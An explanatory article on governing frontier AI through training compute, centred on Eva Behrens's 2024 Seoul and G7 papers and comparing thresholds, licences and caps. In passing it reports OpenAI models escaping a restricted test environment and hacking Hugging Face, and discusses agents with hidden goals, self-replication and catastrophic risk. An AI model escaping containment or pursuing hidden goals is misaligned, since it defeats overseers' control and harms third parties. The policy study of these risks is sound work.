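# Eva Behrens on limiting the compute used to train frontier AI

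## What is a limit on training compute, and who is Eva Behrens?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, so governments have begun to use training compute to identify the models that worry them most. The United States and the European Union wrote training compute thresholds into their AI rules in 2023 and 2024, though the United States has since revoked its rule. Some campaigners want a stricter limit that would ban anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of compute.

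Eva Behrens is an AI policy researcher who argued in 2024 that states should govern the most powerful AI systems through the compute used to train them. Behrens was then at the International Center for Future Generations (ICFG), a think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations, and made the argument in two short papers written with ICFG colleagues David Janků, Bengüsu Özcan and Max Reddel. *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* (2024) is a briefing for governments about to meet in Seoul, and *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management* (2024) is a commentary addressed to the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies.

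### How to count training compute

The model behind a chatbot is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the computer processes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), predicts each next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition. One multiplication or addition of two numbers with a decimal point is a floating point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

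FLOP/s is a different unit with a similar name. It stands for operations per second and measures how fast a chip or a cluster of chips works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares the compute used for a task to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP/s would be the car's speed.

Nobody has to count the operations one by one. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, compares fifteen models with what it calls the standard approximation:

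training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in per token during training. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, occur when the model processes the token. The other four or so occur when the training procedure works backwards through the model to find out how the parameter should change.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example because Meta disclosed the figures. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens of text. The rule gives 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10^25, almost fifty times the compute it used to train the largest Llama 2 model. A cluster that sustained 10^18 FLOP/s would need about 440 days for this run,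 and a cluster ten times as fast would need 44. Both would use the same training compute, so a law based on FLOP would apply equally to both, while a law based on cluster size might apply only to the faster one.

The table compares that run with some others. The figures for the older models come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), and those for Qwen3-8B and Trinity Large come from *UberWeb*.

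| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.5 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.6 × 10^23 |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion active, 400 billion in all | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |

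A model's training compute depends on both its size and the amount of text it is trained on. Gopher has four times the parameters of Chinchilla but took about the same compute, because its developers trained it on far less text. Qwen3-8B is far smaller than GPT-3 but took over five times as much compute.

Trinity Large is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it uses only a fraction of its parameters on any one token. The formula should include only these active parameters, because the others do no arithmetic for that token. Using all 400 billion would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about thirty times too much, and would wrongly place the model above Llama 3.1 405B.

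A developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before training starts, and so knows roughly how much compute a run will use before paying for it. This is a large part of why training compute appeals to lawmakers as a measure. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists the other reasons: training requires compute, the amount is objective, and outsiders can verify it afterwards.

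*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* finds no agreed standard for what to include in the total. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out test runs and post-training, the later stages in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and improve particular skills. Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10^25 covers only pre-training. Under the EU's AI Act, the total also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Neither method counts the compute used to run a model after its public release, which for a popular model can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude.

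### Why compute became a stand-in for capability

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published the best-known statement of the link between compute and capability, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They measured how a language model's loss, which is its error in predicting text, changes as developers enlarge the model, give it more data or train it with more compute. They found that loss falls as a power law in each of the three, with some of the trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude.

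In a power law, loss is proportional to compute raised to a small negative exponent. Multiplying the compute by ten therefore cuts the loss by the same percentage for a small model as for a giant one, and each further cut of that size takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Developers could forecast how much a bigger run would lower the loss, and they kept scaling up. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. Growth on that scale began well before 2020, so the scaling laws explain why it continued better than why it started. Behrens and colleagues cite the paper in their G7 commentary as evidence that more powerful models have taken more compute to train.

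Loss is an abstract quantity, and lawmakers care about what a model can do. Meta's Llama 3 models give a rough idea of how that relates to compute. By the rule of thumb, the models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters took about 7 × 10^23, 6 × 10^24 and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that they scored 32.8, 46.7 and 51.1 per cent on GPQA, a test of hard science questions. Scores rose with compute, but the ninefold increase from the smallest model to the middle one came with a gain of 14 points, and the further sixfold increase came with a gain of four. Meta also used its largest model to improve the smaller two during post-training, so their scores partly reflect compute that isn't counted in their own figures.

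Individual skills can improve even less regularly. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, early versions scored close to zero on a benchmark of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the scoring, because a test that gives no credit for a nearly correct sum will show a sudden jump even when the underlying improvement is gradual. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* replies that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, since a sum is either right or wrong. Either way, the scaling laws do not identify an amount of compute at which models become dangerous. A legislator who writes 10^25 FLOP into a rule is judging where to start worrying, and that judgement will go out of date as better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability.

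### Thresholds, licences and caps

Laws can attach very different consequences to the same compute threshold. Suppose a law sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a company plans a training run that would use 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

If the number is a compute threshold, the company may exceed it, but doing so brings duties such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities. The EU AI Act uses 10^25 in this way. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends that governments use the number only as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and update it over time.

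If the number marks where a company needs a licence, the company must wait for permission. The campaign group PauseAI Germany asks for such a system in an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme* (2026). An international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve training runs, and technical limits would determine which systems need approval.

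Under a compute cap, any training run above the limit is illegal, and nobody can give permission for it. The main provision of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft that Andrea Miotti helped write, is a ban on developing AI systems above a set amount of compute.

An author's choice of word doesn't reliably show which of these they mean. PauseAI Germany calls its limits *Schwellenwerte*, German for "thresholds", though a company above them would need a licence. A more reliable test is what happens to the company with the 3.8 × 10^25 run, and who has to act. Under a threshold, the company can train unless a regulator finds grounds to step in. Under a licence, the company has to satisfy the authority before it can train. Under a cap, the run can't go ahead unless the rule itself changes, whatever the evidence about that particular model.

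Some proposals have features of both a licence and a cap. A ban that lasts until developers prove their systems safe is formally a licence, but it works as a cap as long as nobody knows how to prove this. PauseAI Germany wants a similar ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. States would prohibit it in international law and lift the ban only if there were broad scientific consensus that development is safe and strong public approval.

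The three uses also require different levels of accuracy. Compute is a rough measure of a model's capability and a rougher measure of its danger. If a harmless model exceeds a threshold, its developer has to do some paperwork and testing, but if it exceeds a cap, it can't be built at all. The argument made in most of the legal and policy literature, that compute is a good filter, is therefore not enough on its own to justify a cap.

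### Behrens's career and the two papers of 2024

Behrens came to AI through industrial and technology policy. The Centre for Future Generations' profile *Eva Behrens* lists degrees in mechanical engineering and China studies and a master's in public administration from University College London, where Behrens also researched national innovation systems. Behrens previously worked on strategic foresight at the Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD) and, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Eva Behrens*, on industrial policy and economic relations between Europe and China at the Federation of German Industries.

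Behrens then became a policy fellow at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, where she wrote about European AI policy. One piece, *5 Q's for Emre Kazim, COO and Co-Founder of Holistic AI*, is an interview with the co-founder of a London firm that audits algorithms. It covers public trust in AI systems and how to check them, not the control of chips.

Behrens moved to the Centre for Future Generations in June 2023, according to The Org's *Eva Behrens*, a third-party career profile. The Seoul briefing of May 2024 gives Behrens's title as Policy Researcher for advanced AI. In January 2025 the Centre listed Behrens as "Advanced AI Researcher – Policy", with a special interest in international coordination and research interests that included hardware and risk management. The G7 commentary reflects those interests, since it treats large computing clusters as something governments can track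 and China as essential to the effort.

Behrens's work after January 2025 is uncertain. A March 2026 Centre for Future Generations page of advanced AI researchers lists Janků and Özcan but not Behrens. This is weak evidence that Behrens had left, because Behrens's job title was slightly different. The think tank has since handed its whole AI programme to a new organisation, Arq, under Reddel, as it announced in *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*. The Org lists Behrens as a current Polaris Fellow at Entrepreneur First, but the entry is hard to rely on because it gives a start date of January 2023, before Behrens joined the think tank.

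Both papers are joint work, and neither separates Behrens's views from those of the other three. The briefing lists Behrens first and as the contact for questions, although the Centre for Future Generations' web version now lists only Janků, Özcan and Reddel as authors. The Istituto Affari Internazionali, an Italian foreign policy institute, published the commentary, which is dated 22 May 2024. According to the Centre's copy, the institute invited the piece for Italy's presidency of the G7.

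Both papers date from a busy half-year in AI diplomacy. On 30 October 2023 the G7 published its Hiroshima principles for developers of advanced AI, and President Biden signed an executive order with reporting rules for very large training runs. Two days later the United Kingdom opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where representatives of 28 countries discussed frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the day. In the summit's declaration, the signatories acknowledged that such systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and committed to keep working together on the risks. South Korea was to host the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024.

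AI advanced quickly between the two meetings. Behrens and colleagues pointed to the video generator Sora, AlphaGeometry's solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems and the software engineering agent Devin as things people had thought impossible before Bletchley. They also saw two gaps in what governments had agreed. The Bletchley signatories had recognised catastrophic risks but had not agreed how to identify the systems that posed them. And much of the official effort, including the work of the UK's new AI Safety Institute, went into testing existing models, whereas the G7 commentary called for safeguards that apply before development begins. An amount of training compute could fill both gaps, because a developer can calculate it in advance.

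The EU had reached a similar view by then. Its member states gave final approval to the AI Act, which includes a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, on 21 May, the day the Seoul summit opened. Two months later Meta publicly released Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained using nearly four times that amount of compute.

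## What did Behrens propose, and is it a cap?

Behrens's published proposals, in two 2024 papers, do not include a cap on training compute. The G7 commentary recommends that states record who owns large computing clusters and what people use them for. The Seoul briefing is stricter. It would ban anyone from openly releasing a model trained with 10^25 FLOP or more, or from building what it calls a long-term planning agent, but a company could obey both bans and still train a model of any size.

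### Why the rules should start before training

The commentary argues for early safeguards because safety tests only show how a model behaved on the tasks that the testers chose. Behrens and colleagues point out that experts understand too little of what happens inside these models to generalise from the results. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere, and even weaker evidence about the next, larger model. Meanwhile, developers release more powerful systems every few months. The four authors don't want to rely on finding dangers after a developer has built the model. The dangers they list include autonomous weapons deployed on a large scale, misinformation campaigns that destabilise governments, and a smarter-than-human system that accidentally causes human extinction.

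A rule that applies so early must rely on something that can be measured before the model exists. Developers need algorithms, data and chips, and the authors call control over chips "the most convenient lever" of the three. This claim concerns how easy compute is to govern and doesn't establish how well the amount of compute predicts a model's danger.

They give four reasons, which they take from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2024 report by Girish Sastry and colleagues. Nineteen experts in policy, law and machine learning wrote it, according to *What role can “compute” play in AI governance?*, an announcement by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Compute is detectable, since a frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of power. It is quantifiable, since officials can count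 chips and look up how fast they run. It is physically excludable, since a supplier can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas anyone who has seen an algorithm can write it down again and anyone with a dataset can copy it. The chip supply chain is also highly concentrated, so governments would have to deal with only a few companies.

An authority that only keeps records needs compute to be detectable and quantifiable. To withhold compute from someone, it also needs compute to be excludable, and the concentrated supply chain makes refusal easier to enforce. A cap would depend on all four properties. Behrens and colleagues use them mainly to justify record-keeping, and leave withholding compute to an organisation that might exist later.

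None of the four properties links compute to danger. For that, the authors rely on the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues and on the cost of the largest runs, which then needed chips worth tens of millions of dollars. They infer that a rule aimed at high concentrations of compute would not affect the vast majority of AI models.

### The consortium and its registry

They propose an International Compute Governance Consortium (ICGC). The G7 would help to found it, but any country could join and the members would govern it together. The authors think coherent international action is impossible without some major countries outside the G7, above all China. They suggest recruiting members through the AI summits and the G20, which includes China and India. They expect national interests to be an obstacle. France, for example, was planning to invest massively in its own AI industry.

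The consortium would first find out who has the compute. Anyone with a large cluster located or operating in a member state would have to report its location and capacity to a Global Compute Registry, and report again if the cluster changed owners, especially if part of it went to a non-member. Owners who let others use their clusters would also have to verify each user's identity and report the type of use, such as whether the user was training a general or a specialised model and what risks they foresaw. Behrens and colleagues compare this with the "Know Your Customer" rules that require banks to verify their clients' identities. The registry would publish an annual report on how much compute exists worldwide and how fast it is likely to grow.

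The registry would record only the speed of clusters, but multiplying speed by time gives the most compute that an owner could have put into a model, even if the owner lied about what the cluster was doing. For example, a cluster that sustains 10^18 FLOP/s cannot reach 10^25 FLOP in less than about 116 days. A customer could still get around this by renting from several owners at once. Identity checks would help to catch that, as long as somebody compared the reports.

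The consortium would also run a Compute Resource Impact Assessment, a protocol to set and regularly revise the amounts of training compute above which a powerful AI system counts as high-risk. The commentary proposes no number of its own and cites the EU's threshold only as a precedent. It also doesn't explain how assessors would decide where to set a threshold. The obvious evidence is how models of different sizes perform in tests, but the commentary's argument for acting early is that such tests are unreliable.

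Besides high-risk models, the assessment would examine the carbon footprint of clusters and chip factories, and how compute is spread across sectors, populations and regions. The authors worry that poorer regions have too little compute for harmless and useful research, which would widen gaps in growth, education and employment. So the same body would look for places with too little compute as well as dangerous concentrations of it.

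All this information might one day support another organisation with much more power. It would manage access to compute so that malicious actors and those with unsafe practices could not get "enough compute to cause significant damage". Behrens and colleagues describe it in one sentence and don't say who would judge a practice unsafe or how much compute is enough. In any case, the limit would depend on who wanted the compute, and a developer with a clean record could presumably train models of any size.

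The consortium itself would have almost no way to enforce compliance. Owners "would be required" to report, but the proposal gives the consortium no inspectors, no right to enter data centres and no penalty for a false or missing report. Crossing a threshold would also have no consequence beyond the label "high-risk". Perhaps member states would fill these gaps in their own laws. A five-page commentary can't settle everything, but this one offers no way to deal with owners who would not register because they have something to hide.

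### What the Seoul briefing would prohibit

Behrens and colleagues made five recommendations in their briefing for the Seoul summit. Two are about the summits, which they said should take place twice a year and cover only catastrophic risks. The other three are about AI systems.

Behrens proposed that governments officially recognise 10^25 FLOP of training compute as the mark of a high-risk model, and regulate models at or above it "accordingly". The briefing doesn't specify what that regulation would contain. It presents the threshold as a shared baseline for future rules that would separate a small number of high-risk models from the rest. The EU's AI Act used the same figure and the US executive order used 10^26, both for reporting requirements.

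The briefing is much more definite about open release. It recommends that governments prohibit developers from open-sourcing any model trained with 10^25 FLOP or more. In practice, open-sourcing a model means publishing its weights (its trained parameters). Training such a model takes considerable expertise and money, but using a finished one costs little, and Behrens and colleagues fear that people would use it for persuasion, cyberattacks or making powerful bioweapons. A developer also can't recall weights that other people have downloaded. Behrens and colleagues expected little harm to open research because the models that researchers use are typically smaller. Within two months, Llama 3.1 405B had become an exception to that pattern. Under the briefing's rule, Meta could have trained that model and sold access to it, but could not have published its weights.

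The remaining recommendation is that governments prohibit the development of long-term planning agents until developers know how to build "understandable, transparent, fully controllable" ones. Behrens and colleagues define these agents as AI systems that can devise and carry out complex, multi-step strategies, guided by rewards that humans assign and by internal goals that the system generates itself and that its makers cannot see. Such a system might develop goals its makers never intended. Behrens and colleagues describe the ban as a precaution and say the world would not lose the eventual benefits. The briefing links to work on the AI researcher Michael Cohen's website for the idea of long-term planning agents.

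This ban is hard to apply because of how it defines a long-term planning agent. Testers can observe what a system can do, but the definition also covers hidden goals, which current tests cannot clearly document, as the briefing acknowledges. Devin, the software engineering agent that the briefing mentions, evidently carried out tasks with many steps, but it was a long-term planning agent only if it also had opaque goals of its own. Regulators could almost never use the ban if they had to prove that a system had such goals. If multi-step planning were enough, the ban would cover many commercial products, including ones with no known tendency to pursue goals of their own.

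The wording is also slightly contradictory, because an agent with transparent goals isn't a long-term planning agent under the briefing's definition, so no developer could ever build a transparent one. Still, the intention is clear enough: developers may build capable planners once they can see and control what those planners are trying to achieve. The ban doesn't depend on the amount of compute used, so it could apply to a small model as easily as a large one.

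### Should the 10^25 line move up or down?

The briefing says that governments must periodically lower the 10^25 threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. If better algorithms let a developer reach a given capability with half the compute, a threshold meant to catch that capability has to fall by half.

The argument from hardware is weaker. A faster chip performs the same operations sooner and more cheaply, but a model still needs the same number of them to reach a given capability. Better hardware lets more developers reach the threshold, which already applies to them once they do. A better argument, which the briefing doesn't make, might be that cheap hardware lets people get more out of a finished model by using more compute to run it, for instance by having it work on a problem for longer.

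The web version of the briefing keeps this passage but opens with an undated note under which governments should instead raise the threshold if developers release models at or above it and people eventually consider them safe. According to the note, 10^25 stood for the "unknown frontier", beyond which models have unknown capabilities and levels of safety. The note appears only on that page, which omits Behrens's name, so it is unclear whether Behrens supports raising the threshold this way.

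One rule could do both jobs if it tracked capability. Suppose that regulators judge a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP to be safe. The note would have them raise the threshold to that amount. If training methods have meanwhile become twice as efficient, developers can get beyond that model's capabilities with anything over 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold belongs there. If methods have become eight times as efficient, it belongs at 5 × 10^24, which is below where it started. In general:

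new threshold = compute of the most capable model judged safe ÷ gain in training efficiency since that model

The threshold would rise when safety assessments advanced faster than training methods, and fall when they advanced more slowly. Neither version of the briefing contains such a formula, and a regulator that had only the two sentences could justify either raising or lowering the threshold.

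Even with a formula, somebody would have to decide whether a model was safe. Neither version of the briefing specifies who, and the G7 commentary gives good reasons to doubt that anyone can yet judge this reliably. A mistake would be more serious because the ban on open release depends on the same threshold. A model that is safe while its developer filters requests and watches for misuse might become unsafe once anybody can download it and remove the safeguards. If governments raised the threshold because of the developer's safeguards, they would also make it legal to publish the weights, and lowering the threshold later would not recover weights that had already been published.

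A threshold of 10^25 FLOP probably didn't mark the frontier even in May 2024. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its training compute, but the research group Epoch AI, whose database the briefing links to, has estimated it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate is rough, but it would have to be more than double the true figure for GPT-4 to fall below the threshold. The note's wording, "if and when models are released at or above this threshold", implies that none had yet been released, but by Epoch AI's estimate GPT-4 had passed the threshold fourteen months before the briefing.

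The word "unknown" is easier to defend than "frontier". Millions of people had used GPT-4 for a year without catastrophe, which is some evidence of safety but not the understanding the authors wanted. Still, the American figure of 10^26, about five times the estimate for GPT-4, would have been a better place to mark the start of unexplored territory. The lower figure makes more sense as a precaution that the EU had already adopted.

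### Threshold, licence or cap

Crossing a threshold triggers duties, a licensing rule requires permission, and a cap allows no exceptions. The measures in the two papers fall into different categories, and some don't depend on training compute at all.

| Measure | What brings it into play | What follows | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Compute Registry | Owning a large cluster | Report location, capacity and changes of ownership | Threshold, on hardware |
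| Identity checks | Giving someone access to a large cluster | Verify the user and report the use | Threshold, on hardware |
| Impact assessment | Training above an amount still to be set | The model counts as high-risk | Threshold |
| Possible later access body | Malicious intent or unsafe practices | Too little compute to do serious damage | Licence |
| High-risk classification | Training with 10^25 FLOP or more | Regulation, with the content left open | Threshold |
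| Ban on open release | Training with 10^25 FLOP or more | Nobody may publish the weights | Cap, on release |
| Ban on long-term planning agents | Planning ability and hidden goals | No development until proven safe | Licence on paper, cap in practice |

A company that planned a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP could go ahead under every measure that uses a number. It would have to report its cluster, follow whatever rules governments had written for high-risk models, and keep the weights private. Only the ban on long-term planning agents could stop it from building the model, whatever the size of the run. Because nobody in 2024 knew how to prove such an agent safe, that ban would have been absolute in practice from its first day.

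Behrens and colleagues rely most heavily on the 10^25 threshold in their ban on open release. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends a more modest use of a threshold, which is to identify models for notification and further scrutiny, with the results helping to determine which safeguards are appropriate. Under the briefing's ban, a model above the threshold must stay closed whatever its evaluations show, at least until governments move the threshold or a future summit agrees on the security protocol for open-sourcing that Behrens and colleagues also request. If compute is a poor guide to danger, the ban withholds harmless models from people who might have used them.

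### Did Behrens later argue for a cap?

No known article, post or interview under Behrens's full name calls for a compute cap or a pause in AI development. The next relevant text, *Policy Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, is milder than the Seoul briefing. Behrens and Özcan wrote it at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) for the Paris summit of February 2025. The web version, *AI risk thresholds*, now lists only Özcan. Behrens's name is also gone from the Seoul page, most likely because CFG removes former staff from its website. There is no sign that Behrens disowned either text.

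In the Paris paper, Behrens and Özcan ask governments to agree on international risk thresholds for advanced AI, as they have for nuclear power and aviation. Until the science matures, they would use interim thresholds based on expert consensus, a method they say is common in radiology and food safety. They argue that imperfect thresholds protect the public better than no standards. The interim thresholds would combine training compute with dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help someone synthesise biological agents, replicate itself, or improve its own code.

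The stated purpose of the paper's "upper threshold of computing power" is to signal that a model may pose particularly significant risks, though the phrase sounds like a cap. Behrens and Özcan don't choose a number, and mention 10^25 and 10^26 only as precedents. They also leave out the bans on open release and on long-term planning agents. Their enforcement proposals go some way beyond the G7 commentary, since they ask every participating country to create a regulator by the end of 2025 and to ensure compliance through oversight. They mention licences and inspections as things that nuclear regulators do, and leave each country to design its own body.

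A much more drastic proposal appeared on the forum LessWrong under the username eva_b. The profile gives no surname, so the post is not sound evidence of what Behrens thinks. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* summarises a plan for a coalition of smaller states to stop anyone, including superpowers, from building superintelligence. Members would start with export controls, escalate through sanctions to full economic isolation, and in extreme cases claim a right of self-defence. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht attributes what appears to be the same plan to the organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, and sees no way the US government would let another country dictate its AI policy.

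Even this post sets no compute limit of its own. It recommends pairing the coalition with a verification framework and gives the one proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as an example. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that this framework would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP.

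## How does the proposal compare with the EU AI Act and with treaties that ban large training runs?

The EU's AI Act and the Seoul briefing both use a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the Act imposes weaker rules above it. A company that exceeds the threshold in Europe has to notify the European Commission, test its model and keep it secure, but the Act doesn't ban it from publishing the weights afterwards. Outright bans on large training runs exist only in proposals, and their thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand.

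### What 10^25 does in the EU AI Act

The Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". These are mainly models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the law uses training compute as a proxy. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, regulators presume that a model has such capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

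According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue in the notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds the model equally capable or influential. The threshold therefore determines whether the developer must show that a model doesn't belong in the category or the Commission must show that it does.

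A company planning a training run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would have to notify the Commission but could start training without waiting for an answer. Article 55 then requires it to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. These duties could serve as the regulation that the Seoul briefing left unspecified.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A model could lose access to the European market if its developer breaks the rules, but the Act doesn't make any amount of training compute illegal.

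### Will the EU raise its threshold?

In early 2023 GPT-4 was probably the only public model above 10^25 FLOP. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than thirty, partly from its own estimates. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that, as of April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which would provide an official count, but none appears to be public yet.

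The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, secondary legislation that needs no new vote on the AI Act, though Parliament or the member states can object. In 2025 its Joint Research Centre published advice on this from four outside experts, Alexander Erben, Max Negele, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla. *Training Compute Thresholds* (which shares its main title with a 2024 paper by Heim and Leonie Koessler) recommended raising the threshold to 10^26, because 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. At 10^26, Llama 3.1 405B would no longer qualify on compute alone.

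Erben and colleagues want the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, about as many as a regulator can examine properly. They suggest reviewing it twice a year, and one of their options is to keep it at a tenth of the largest known training run. The threshold would then rise as training runs grow, which suits a regulator that wants to study the newest models. This is almost the opposite of the briefing's plan to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, which is better suited to catching a particular ability. A cap that rose with the largest run would never stop anyone for long.

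The Commission has been slow to revise the threshold. In July 2025 it was planning to brief member states on an update that September, according to Bertuzzi (2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to relieve their own companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to one. Lawmakers amended other parts of the Act in 2026, but the official text of 27 July still sets the threshold at 10^25.

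### Enforcement depends on what companies report

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a *New York Times* figure of only about 40 people in the office's AI safety unit. According to the same reporting, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, but the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may still cover models that a company never releases, so the exemption may be narrower than it looks.

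In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents. That month three civil society groups wrote to EU leaders, saying that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the groups asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

Checking a declared compute figure is fairly simple in principle. Erben and colleagues would have developers calculate it in two ways, once from the model's parameters and training data and once from the hardware. For a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the hardware records might show 10,000 chips that each sustained 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s for 110 days. The regulator would ask for an explanation if the two results differed widely.

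Undeclared training runs are harder to find. To detect them, Erben and colleagues suggest a database of large clusters and identity checks on cloud customers, which are also the main parts of the registry in the G7 commentary. They doubt that the Act gives regulators the authority to require such checks. The EU therefore has the threshold that Behrens and colleagues wanted to build on, but lacks the independent records needed to check whether developers are honest about crossing it.

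### Higher thresholds in the United States and in Juijn's proposal

President Biden's executive order required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and clusters capable of 10^20 FLOP/s, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and all developers of such models must report critical safety incidents. New York's similar RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Neither law forbids training above its threshold.

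Daan Juijn, a colleague of Behrens, made a separate proposal in CFG's *Advanced AI*, a 2024 study for European policymakers. Juijn thought the AI Act might be too weak for models due as soon as 2025, and recommended adding a third tier of rules above the existing two for general-purpose models. Models above an additional compute threshold, which the recommendations don't specify, would be presumed to pose "severe systemic risk". Their developers would have to limit the dangerous capabilities that form during training and prevent hazardous weights from spreading before deployment. These duties are closer to a licence than anything in the Act because they cover the training process itself, but developers would still decide the size of the run.

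Juijn also wanted the EU and the United States to share information about training runs above 10^26 FLOP and clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s. Other G7 countries could join later. This group would be smaller than the consortium in the G7 commentary, which Behrens and colleagues thought needed China, and it would have been easier to set up while both the EU and the United States had reporting rules. The American rules ended when Trump revoked the order. Juijn's advice that a short-staffed AI Office should first evaluate the models with the most compute remains more relevant.

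### Proposals for a real cap

The 2023 treaty draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil leaves the parties to agree on the level of its compute cap. They would also negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce the cap, prepare emergency plans and protect whistleblowers.

Later authors proposed specific numerical limits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify thresholds. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) would ban training above 10^27 FLOP, require a licence from 10^25 FLOP, and set a maximum speed of 10^20 FLOP/s. Unlike a training cap, a speed limit restricts the computing power a company can give a finished model to get far more work out of it each day. A cluster running at the maximum speed would take 116 days to reach Aguirre's training limit.

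*A Narrow Path* (2025), a plan by Miotti and colleagues, uses the same two training-compute figures as Behrens's proposal, but its limit on computing speed is ten times lower. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues would set the ban on training runs at 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which the EU begins discussions with the developer.

The strictest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The LessWrong post by eva_b cites this MIRI framework, with its ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, as an example. The United States and China would lead the coalition behind it. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval, and inspectors could pause them. Smaller runs would be free of controls.

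| Proposal or law | Duties or permission | Ban on training | Limit on hardware or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul briefing | Regulation from 10^25 FLOP, and no open release | None based on compute | None |
| EU AI Act | Notification, testing and security above 10^25 | None | None |
| California's law | Safety plans and incident reports above 10^26 | None | None |
| Juijn | Shared oversight above 10^26 | None | Oversight above 10^20 FLOP/s |
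| Miotti and Wasil | Not specified | Above an amount to be agreed | Not specified |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Not specified | 10^25 | Not specified |
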